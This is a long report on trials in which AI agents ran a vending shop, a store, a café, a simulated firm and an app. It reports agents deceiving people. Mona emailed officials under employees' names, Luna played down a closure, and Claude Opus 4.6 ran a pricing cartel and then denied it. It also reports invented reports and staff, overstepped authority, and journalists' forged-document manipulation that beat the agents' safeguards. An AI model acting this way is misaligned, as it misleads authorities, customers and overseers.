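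The third agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, was meant to stop the giveaways. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it and ask for approval of financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, clearly replacing some of the discounts and free items. Anthropic does not give the sums involved, so we can't tell whether customers paid more or less overall.

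Seymour was an erratic manager in other ways. In one message, it told Claudius to "build the empire" and said the quarter's sales were $12,287.25 short of the $15,000 target, about $64 less than the shortfall its own figures imply. Some mornings staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped these exchanges.

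Anthropic ranks the procedures among its most effective changes and suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive, Seymour. A compulsory price check brings in the supplier's price, which stays the same however charming the customer is. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, had many of the same blind spots, and heard only Claudius's side of the story, so it was a weak check on Claudius's decisions. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs told Latent Space that Seymour was strict at first but agreed to exceptions when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked better because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

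This ranking is still a judgment. Anthropic never ran the shop with the procedures and without Seymour, or the other way round.

### Onions, wages and a false chief executive

Anthropic found Claudius much better at honest business in phase two, but some employees were not trying to do honest business.

An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. The Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Neither agent noticed this, and they dropped the plan only because another employee told them about the law.

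When somebody reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had not identified them. It then tried to recruit that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

The vote on a name for the new chief executive went wrong more than once. Petersson told Latent Space that one voter convinced Claudius he was speaking to Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, and that all of Apple's employees supported his suggestion, so it gained 164,000 votes. Another employee persuaded Claudius that his whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and then had it changed to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The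 people running the experiment had to step in and give the post to Seymour.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had begun to lose interest in tricking Claudius, so the company lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern's column *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks from mid-November in which nearly 70 journalists bargained with Claudius, which started with $1,000.

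The newsroom's first version was based on phase one and ran on Sonnet 3.7. While only a few colleagues could reach it, Claudius followed its rules and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. After the rest of the newsroom joined, one reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging altogether, so it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Stern had to approve each purchase in this version, so a human could have stopped all of these orders, but that safeguard doesn't protect a shop if the approver is enjoying the experiment.

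After a week the newsroom got the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It could place orders of up to $80 each without approval. It rejected requests for lower prices until the same reporter produced a forged company document and forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes were probably fraudulent, and Seymour demanded that a board member confirm them. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

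So the agents detected the trick and named the right test for it, but failed because they didn't stick to that test. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window may have filled up with conversation, causing it to lose track of its original goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions ordinary customers use. About six months later, Andon Labs' Vendo rejected a forged letter from Fortune's journalists. This is some evidence of progress, although refusing once is much easier than refusing repeatedly for three weeks.

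### The people behind the profit

Both phases of the Anthropic machine relied on human input, although Lichtenberg describes its premise as an agent running a business without any. In phase two, people still received the goods, stacked the shelves in three cities and engraved the cubes. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase. Unlike the newsroom, with its $80 allowance, Anthropic made no exceptions to this rule. People also rewrote the agents' instructions when the agents misbehaved, and rescued them from situations like the onion contract. Anthropic says the agents needed "a great deal of human support".

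Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, which covers its seven machines at several companies, shows how much the approvals could matter. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and used it to persuade an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The sale didn't go through because a person had to make the final purchase. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a million dollars. Staff handled refunds by hand. Andon Labs reported that even with regular intervention, none of the agents had made a meaningful profit by then, on total sales of more than $14,000.

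The shop became profitable soon afterwards. The Decoder reads Anthropic's chart as showing a profit every week from October 2025. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, but the newer model may not explain the profit, because the tools, the instructions and the range of products also changed during phase two. Anthropic says that it kept adjusting the system throughout, with no clean break between the phases. The chart also adds all the locations together, so part of the improvement comes from new machines with new customers. Anthropic reports no test of the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old ones, which it would have needed to separate these causes.

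Anthropic acknowledges that it also helped when its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. The newsroom trial suggests that this mattered a lot. In November 2025, when Anthropic's shop was making money every week, a similar pair of agents running on Sonnet 4.5 gave away its stock to the journalists. The newsroom's machine was new and the two setups may have differed in other ways, but the most obvious difference was that the journalists were still pressing for deals.

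Anthropic also does not say whether the profit accounts for the wages of everyone who helped or the cost of running the models. A shop with sales of a few hundred dollars on a good day would struggle to pay for even one part-time assistant. Petersson told Fortune that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". That may fairly describe the weekly figures, but the shop had free premises and a good deal of skilled help.

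Humans probably do a smaller share of the work now. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund said that with a newer Sonnet model Claudius was less inclined to quote prices that were too low, and that the agents could buy from Amazon themselves. Seymour had taken over new projects while Claudius handled daily requests, but they did not always coordinate well. Seymour once ordered Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius was already at the checkout and read the message only after completing the purchase. By the time of the interview, Andon Labs had also moved on to a full-sized store and a café.

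### Training to be helpful

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems come from their training to be helpful. AI companies train their models to satisfy the person they are talking to, and a shopkeeper who does that will give too much away. Anthropic wrote that the agents made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon Labs came to the same view. In the most expensive example it gives, an agent running a "happy hour" agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

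The explanation fits the discounts, the free tungsten and Seymour's 800 or more approvals. It also fits Andon Labs' observation that reminding an agent of its profit goal often brought it back into line, as one would expect if the agent had merely put the latest customer ahead of that goal. It may also explain some of the falsehoods. When a customer asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team of four and named its members, so the problem is evidently not confined to Claude.

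Eagerness to please doesn't explain some other failures. A shopkeeper eager to please, or eager for money, would have sold Irn-Bru to somebody who badly wanted it. An illegally low wage is not generous to the worker. A ruthless trader equally ignorant of the law would also have signed the onion contract. The blazer pleased nobody. The newsroom agents did eventually give people what they wanted, but only after identifying the forgery and resisting it for a while, so the overfull context window is at least as good an explanation. Petersson combines the two explanations. He guesses that when two agents talk for hours, their own words crowd out everything else in the context, and they go back to behaving more like the assistants they were trained to be.

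Later models make it harder to believe that this training always makes an agent too accommodating. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, also trained to be a helpful assistant, steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers in Vending-Bench's competitive mode and months later denied having done so. It had been instructed to maximise profit. The comparison is loose because its rivals were other agents in a simulation, not colleagues asking for a favour. But it suggests that a company could stop the giveaways and get a different problem, and that either kind of agent would still need a person to point out what it had missed, as with the onions.

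### Project Deal

People approved the purchases in Project Vend, but in December 2025 Anthropic tested a market in which agents traded employees' belongings without consulting them. For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one all-Opus run was binding, and participants afterwards handed over the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. In the mixed runs, participants with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more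 than a Haiku seller for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Participants barely noticed, rating deals by the two models as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. The agents did well without supervision here, but the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, the stakes were small, and Anthropic had not set the market up to be adversarial. The short interviews also left out things the agents needed to know, and one agent bought a participant a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

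## A San Francisco store and a Stockholm café under AI managers

In April 2026 Andon Labs, the start-up that built Anthropic's office shop, opened two businesses and put an AI agent in charge of each. Andon Market sells candles, books, games and snacks in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. Andon Café serves coffee and sandwiches in the Vasastan district of Stockholm. Both have to cover rent and wages from sales to passers-by, whereas the office shop had free premises and customers who worked upstairs. Neither had made a profit when journalists last reported on it, in August for the store and November for the café.

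### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco store at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's mission was to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The store opened on 10 April.

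Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes how it watches the shop through security cameras and acts through email, a phone line and the card. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares its role to a chief executive's. Luna also found painters and contractors on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report.

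People did the work that required a body or a legal identity. Andon Labs obtained the lease and permits. Attendants open the store, stack the shelves and watch for shoplifters. Fortune reports that they work for Andon Labs, not Luna, and have guaranteed pay. If Luna cancels a shift, someone at Andon Labs handles the worker's pay.

It is harder to establish how often people step in between those fixed points. Thirteen days after the opening, sceptics on the programmers' forum Hacker News asked for logs that would separate human decisions from the agent's. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It wrote that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, taken art on consignment and changed the staff schedule that week, all without approval. When a checkout tool broke, it reported the fault to "the Board", its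 name for the people it answers to. The post contains no logs, and a language model's account of its own independence is weak evidence. Still, the post's description of people fixing the tools while Luna does the buying fits the other reports.

### Andon Café

The café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Mona a short initial brief to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it lacked.

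Mona drew up a prioritized list of tasks after Andon Labs sent it the lease. The critical ones included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona then arranged electricity and internet, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas.

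Mona's main obstacle was that it could not use BankID, the electronic identity system, without which running a business in Sweden is almost impossible. tportal's Croatian report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* describes how the agent chose suppliers that did not require BankID. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with the utility Vattenfall for that reason alone, without comparing prices, so if the price was bad, the café will be paying it until 2029. People handled the tasks for which Mona found no workaround, such as the business registration and tax filings.

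Mona also dealt badly with the authorities. It applied for the outdoor seating with its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for correction. While applying for an alcohol licence, it emailed officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it had concluded that they would take a real person more seriously. After a warning it promised to stop, but it soon wrote under another colleague's name. This is the most serious failure at either business because Mona misled a public authority and the human correction did not last.

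Baristas make the coffee, serve the customers and receive Mona's instructions on Slack. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side but rarely comes in, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*. By the time of the visit described in that article, no later than mid-June, Andon Labs had switched Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. The café's record therefore covers at least two systems, and the later results can't be attributed to Gemini.

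### Napkins, eggs and candles

Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a very small café. It placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the context window. She says that once an old order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" (Associated Press, quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

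The explanation makes sense for goods that Mona bought repeatedly. Unless it has kept a note of an order and looks it up, Mona has no information that the cupboard is full, while a human manager would see the napkins every time she opened the door.

Mona also made mistakes because it lacked a working understanding of the kitchen and of what people do in it. A longer memory would have helped only after the first mistake. In its first week of buying stock, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and dropped the idea only after they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf in view of the customers and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' account,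 quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista came in on his day off to receive it. Nextgov seems to describe the same delivery and adds that the driver had no key or door code. On other days Mona bought too much bread, or ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

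The newer model was more careful with stock, at least in how it talked to the staff. One barista said that Mona now checked quantities down to the box and asked why a table had not bought cinnamon buns. But on the day of the visit, Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. Its questions to the staff therefore did not always prevent shortages, though one day is a small sample.

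Luna also ordered far too many candles, and it bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Luna and Mona both lost track of their purchases even though they ran on models from different companies. This suggests a shared cause, which may be the way Andon Labs' scaffold stores information or the limited context windows of language models in general.

### Sales without profit

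PYMNTS used the word "boomed" in its headline, based on the café's revenue in its first two weeks, which was 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) before any costs. Mona had also made two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to put its name on a pastry for three months. If the revenue total includes both deals, they made up 27% of it. The café also still had to make the 300 coffees, for which it had received $3.17 each.

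Luna's public statements were equally optimistic. It wrote in its post that revenue was growing, and it told the New York Times that the mix of technology and warmth was "resonating". The same Times article put the store's loss at $13,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders were right, since the store had made sales but no profit four months after it opened.

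The most recent evidence on the café is *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), which also covers the cost of running the model. AI companies charge for each token a model reads or writes, so every message Mona handles costs money.

| Date in 2026 | Business | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Store | Loss of $13,000 since 10 April | The Star |
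| Early May | Café | Sales of about $4,660 in two weeks | PYMNTS |
| Before 12 May | Café | Sales of over $5,700; under $5,000 left of more than $21,000 | Associated Press |
| By mid-June | Café | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 | Nextgov |
| Mid-August | Store | Sales, but no profit yet | Stan |
| 12 November | Café | Fewer than ten purchases on most days; on many, token costs match or exceed revenue | Tuutti |

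Reports disagree about how much money the café started with. One figure, 300,000 kronor, is about $28,000 at the exchange rate Nextgov used, while the Associated Press reported about $21,000. Andon Labs may have added funds in between, or the two figures may count different things.

Cash in the bank is also a poor measure of how well a business is doing. The Associated Press notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. If the $13,000 deposit came out of Mona's $21,000 budget, it used up more than half the money, and landlords normally return deposits. The 94% fall that Nextgov calculated for the café's first months therefore exaggerates how badly the café did. But Landymore's figure of $16,000 spent is too low if the takings went into the same account, because Mona would then also have spent the $5,700 from customers, for a total of nearly $22,000.

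By June the café had the equivalent of about $1,700 left, and five months later it was still open and unprofitable. Andon Labs has almost certainly put in more money. An independent café would have had to borrow or close, so the extra money counts as a rescue, and a bigger one than lending Mona a BankID.

### A day's break-even

According to the Ukrainian summary, Luna estimated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Readers can roughly check this estimate against the store's rent, wages and opening hours.

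The rent is $90,000 a year, or $247 a day. Andon Market's website listed opening hours totaling 56 a week. Staffing those hours with one attendant at $22 an hour, the lower of the two wages Luna set, would cost $1,232 a week, or $176 a day. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. If each works 40 hours a week, one at $22 an hour and the other at $24, their wages total $263 a day.

The store also has to buy its stock. Nobody has published its margins, so this section assumes that the stock costs half of what customers pay for it.

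| Per day | One attendant at a time | Two full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $247 | $247 |
| Wages | $176 | $263 |
| Total before goods | $423 | $509 |
| Sales needed to break even | about $850 | about $1,020 |

Luna's $500 is about what the store must have left after paying for its goods, but it would be much too low as a sales target. With the cheaper staffing, $500 in sales would leave $77 for the goods, payroll taxes, electricity and the model. The store would have to sell about 30 of its $28 mugs, or nearly four every opening hour, to reach $850 in sales.

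By the same figures, two weeks of rent and two full-time wages cost about $7,100, so even with no customers the store would not have lost $13,000 in April on those alone. The rest presumably went on decoration, stock or rent from before the opening, so the April loss is weak evidence of what the store loses in an ordinary month.

If nine customers spend $6 each on one of the quiet days that Tuutti describes, the café takes in $54. If Mona's tokens also cost $54 that day, nothing is left for the coffee, the rent or the barista. At $54 a day, the tokens would cost about $1,600 a month, which is cheap compared with a manager's salary. But the cost doesn't fall when customers stay away, because Mona manages around the clock and keeps reading and writing messages. In its first two weeks, the café took in an average of about $330 a day, and the same tokens would have used up about a sixth of that.

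### AI agents as employers

Both agents found and hired staff without much help. Mona read the applications and turned down people with doctorates and engineering careers because they had too little experience making coffee. It first invited candidates to interviews at the café, which it could not attend in person, and then switched to phone calls. One of the baristas it chose had four years' experience, so the screening seems to have worked reasonably well.

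The first line of Mona's job advertisement, as that barista remembers it, said that an AI was doing the hiring. Luna did not always tell applicants this in interviews. One candidate apologised for not being able to see Luna's face and said that Luna's camera was off, and Luna then replied that it was an AI and had no face. He had gone into the interview thinking that a person would judge him. Andon Labs could have prevented this with a one-line instruction to tell applicants that Luna was an AI.

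Luna paid its store lead, Felix Johnson, $24 an hour without health benefits, and paid two women $22. It attributed the difference to Johnson's greater experience. That may be true, but the employees had no evidence for it beyond the explanation from the agent that set their wages.

The agents were worse at scheduling. Luna had no staff booked for opening day, according to SFist (2026), and later in April a scheduling mistake closed the store for three days. Backlund told ABC7 New York that Luna then sent a series of messages playing down the problem (*This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*). In Stockholm, Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Swedish employers are not supposed to do, and booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

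In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and had sometimes left the store closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Over those months it gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the worker's contract.

There were other signs that Luna had lost control. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, retells an episode from Andon Labs' post in which the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time the employee announced a trip to the shops, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store.

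The dismissal relied heavily on people. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann thinks the humans more or less led Luna to the decision, and the wording of the request supports him, because asking whether an employee with 17 late arrivals is "still a good fit" suggests an answer. If Andon Labs had only restored the handbook and waited, it would have learned whether Luna could act on its own policy.

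Luna then moved too quickly, recommending a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed their first interview appointment.

Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the case did not show an AI to be more ruthless. He also told Inc., which Barmann quotes, that companies increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that this could lead to a future people would not want. These statements are compatible because the first is about Luna and the second is about its possible successors. A single dismissal can't settle how harsh AI managers are, and Luna may have delayed this one out of leniency or because it forgot there was a rule to enforce.

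### Experiment or publicity

Andon Labs says it does not want to build a chain of AI-run shops. Its founders expect such businesses to come anyway and would rather be the first to run one, while monitoring every interaction, according to a blog post quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Backlund told Observer that the world lacks good ways to measure AI and that lessons from the store will improve the company's benchmarks.

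The company's history supports this account. In August 2025, after months of running vending machines, Andon Labs wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". Eight months later it gave two agents a lease each, and it told reporters in advance not to expect the store to make much money. It has also published many details that make its agents look foolish, including the eggs, the false names and the forgotten handbook.

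Barmann sees no clear purpose in the store beyond marketing for Andon Labs, and admits that every article about it, including his own, adds to that marketing. Some evidence supports his view. The store's website lists the news organisations that have covered it and calls Luna the "owner", although Andon Labs holds the lease and owes the rent of $270,000 over three years. Andon Labs has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so a reputation for testing agents in public is worth money to it.

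Publicity also interferes with the experiment. The founders, not Luna, decided to leave price tags off the goods so that customers would have to pick up a phone and ask Luna. This makes a good news story but probably loses some sales. Press coverage, on the other hand, brings in visitors who want to see a shop run by an AI. Luna conceded in its post that some customers came for that reason and that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease. The café's trade has fallen since its first fortnight, as it would if curious visitors came only once, though a poorly stocked menu could have the same effect.

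Both descriptions fit. The failures Andon Labs reports are believable because it had little to gain from inventing them. Its claims about how much the agents do alone deserve more caution because those are what attract attention.

Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, raised a different objection, asking the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Luna wrote that if the store failed, the failure would be its own, but Luna can't pay damages or lose a licence. Andon Labs' staff therefore have to answer for decisions they deliberately leave to their AI managers.

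### The same site under a human manager

Andon Labs has called both businesses controlled experiments, but neither has a human-run shop as a control, so any comparison with human management has to be an estimate.

A competent person would have avoided most of the well-known blunders, but they cost little. The ten orders of disposables wasted $106. If the store had been selling enough to break even, closing for three days would have cost it about $1,300 in lost margin, a tenth of the April loss. The eggs and gloves were small purchases compared with the rent.

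Low sales hurt both businesses more. A gift shop in Cow Hollow that costs $7,500 a month needs steady sales whoever manages it, and new shops and cafés often lose money in their first months. A human manager might well have lost money in April too. By November, though, a person would probably have noticed that the café had fewer than ten customers a day and changed the menu, hours or prices, or closed it. The beginners in MerchantBench beat the agents mainly by choosing better products, and a shop full of candles suggests that its AI manager is also weak at choosing them. But a human manager would have attracted far fewer journalists and missed the free advertising.

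A human manager can cost a small shop less than an AI one. The AI draws no salary, but it can't unlock the door, so it needs a paid attendant for every opening hour. A human owner could work the attendant's 56 hours herself and do the ordering when the shop is quiet, which would save the business either a wage or the cost of the tokens. A shop with one person behind the counter also has no separate layer of management to remove. Replacing managers could save a significant amount in a company that does have one, with many employees and mostly on-screen work.

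## Companies staffed by AI agents

Luna and Mona had to manage physical goods and premises, which a software or design firm mostly doesn't. If agents can run any business alone, it should be one whose work is done on computers. Researchers have tested agents on the office tasks of such a firm and on projects that clients normally give to freelancers, and a few people have put agents in charge of whole companies. The agents have improved quickly at the freelance projects, but the companies they ran have earned almost nothing.

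### A simulated software firm

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software start-up to test how much of its office work AI agents can do. The agent uses a browser, a code editor and a command line to work with the company's code repository, shared documents, project tracker and chat system. The 175 tasks cover software development, project management, finance, human resources and administration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the agent's colleagues, each of whom has a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. In some tasks, the agent has to get a missing fact from one of them.

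Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points. Simple programs check most of them, and a language model grades the ones that call for judgment. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it can also earn partial credit:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 80% of the points and then misses the last checkpoint therefore scores only 40% for the task.

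The best agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. These figures imply that it earned about a quarter of the available points, on average, on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses. It took 27 steps per task, at a cost of just over $4. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model that Xu and colleagues added in a revision. The best agent using the older version of their scaffold completed 24.0%, which was probably the record when the benchmark came out in December 2024.

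Some of the agents' failures would be surprising in a human employee. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got the name Chen Xinyi, and ended the task without contacting her. Others could not reach the shared documents because they did not get past a welcome pop-up that needed one click on an "x". When an agent could not find the person it was supposed to ask on the chat system, it changed another user's name to that person's.

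The agents did better at software development than at administration and finance, although most people would find the administrative and financial tasks easier. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because AI companies concentrate on coding, which has plenty of public training data, while firms keep their paperwork private. The weakness makes it harder for agents to run an office, because firms depend heavily on people filling in forms and chasing colleagues for information.

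Dividing the work among several agents did not help either. With the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a single agent completed 8.6% of the tasks and a team of agents completed 4.0%. The team's lead agent passed web tasks to a browsing agent, which often ran out of steps and then failed to resume where it had stopped. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, but it does show that work can be lost when one agent hands it to another.

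Xu and colleagues kept the tasks fairly simple so that software could grade them, and did not have human professionals do them for comparison. They warn against using the scores to predict whether a whole job will disappear. Even so, *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark that gives agents many specialised tools, builds on the same imaginary firm because it resembles real work more closely than other benchmarks do. The 30% score is too old to describe current agents.

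### Real projects, judged as a client would

More recent results come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much remote work AI can automate. It uses real freelance assignments in fields such as architecture, video animation, data analysis and web development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI reports a median of 11.5 hours and $200 per project. The average is about 25 hours, so some projects are much larger.

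Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes a three-point scale on which the work fails, meets the standard or exceeds it. Three people judge each project independently and the majority decides, with a reported agreement of 94.4%. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work meets or exceeds the standard. There is no partial credit, so a building plan that is nearly right counts as a failure.

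The table shows the latest results, from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The dates of the first and last rows come from Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.17% |
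| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

In nine months, the best agent's total rose from 6 acceptable projects to about 39. Better models account for only part of the increase, since the three newer ones also had stronger scaffolds, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. AI companies have released better models since July, so the rate today is probably higher.

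Even a much higher rate would not mean that an agent could run a design studio. If a studio accepted all 240 commissions and sent out Fable 5's work unchecked, about 200 clients would have good reason not to pay. Somebody has to separate the good work from the bad before delivery, and in the benchmark human evaluators do this. An owner might make a viable business at today's rate by accepting only the kinds of project that the agent does well, but then the owner would be making the firm's most important decision.

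Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and a defined result. A firm must find its own clients, work out what they want, agree on a price and collect the money. Its commitments to one client also limit what it can promise others. An agent could complete every project in the index and still fail as a business because it couldn't find clients.

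### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried to build a company out of AI agents for his podcast *Shell Game*. According to Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025), he started from a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that one person with an army of AI agents would soon run a billion-dollar company. Ratliff told Scientific American that he created the agents first and then founded the company, HurumoAI, with them. Two of the agents were his co-founders, and one of those two, Kyle Law, became chief executive.

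The agents designed a logo, built a website and eventually released their own AI service. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that the company still had no income in May 2026.

She also describes an invented progress report and agents with false memories. These two problems can make each other worse. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ratliff discussed agents whose memory is a log that keeps growing. If an agent falsely claims to have finished some work and the claim goes into that log, it can mislead the agent later, as Vendo's purchase notes did. Somebody in an ordinary office would eventually ask to see the work, but another agent may just believe the report.

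Ratliff did a good deal himself. He gave the agents their roles and personalities, and Futurism's *AI From Accounting* describes him as the person "calling the shots". According to the Clearer Thinking interview, the agents also needed triggers to start work and conditions to make them stop, whereas human employees can usually judge this for themselves. Futurism calls Ratliff the only human involved, but Rock-Torcivia mentions a human intern. The agents also had an experienced person above them, because Ratliff had founded start-ups before, according to Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*.

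LinkedIn banned several of the agents' accounts, including Kyle's. A professional network is one of the cheaper ways for a start-up to find its first customers, and a human chief executive would have kept access to it. Businesses need accounts that providers issue only to humans, which also caused Mona's trouble with BankID.

HurumoAI is a single company, and nobody ran a comparable one with human staff. Ratliff was also making a podcast, and routine, competent work would have given him little material, so his stories are probably not a fair sample of what his agents did.

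### A day in charge of an app

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a July 2026 trial in which the research group gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing business and left it alone for 24 hours. The business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. The agent, named Saul, also received a Mac mini with full administrator rights, an email address and $350. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

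Saul began by checking the cash, users and subscriptions. It found several ways to improve the app, correctly located the relevant code and made some changes, but concluded that finding users was a better use of its time. It tried to reach users for most of the day, without success. Bot detection kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from advertising with Apple and Meta. Saul also did not detect that the browser was using up all the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash.

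So Saul paid a testing service $99.50 to have 50 people try the app, and set up the campaign to reward them for buying a subscription. It also sent many unsolicited emails to people who had tested earlier versions. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

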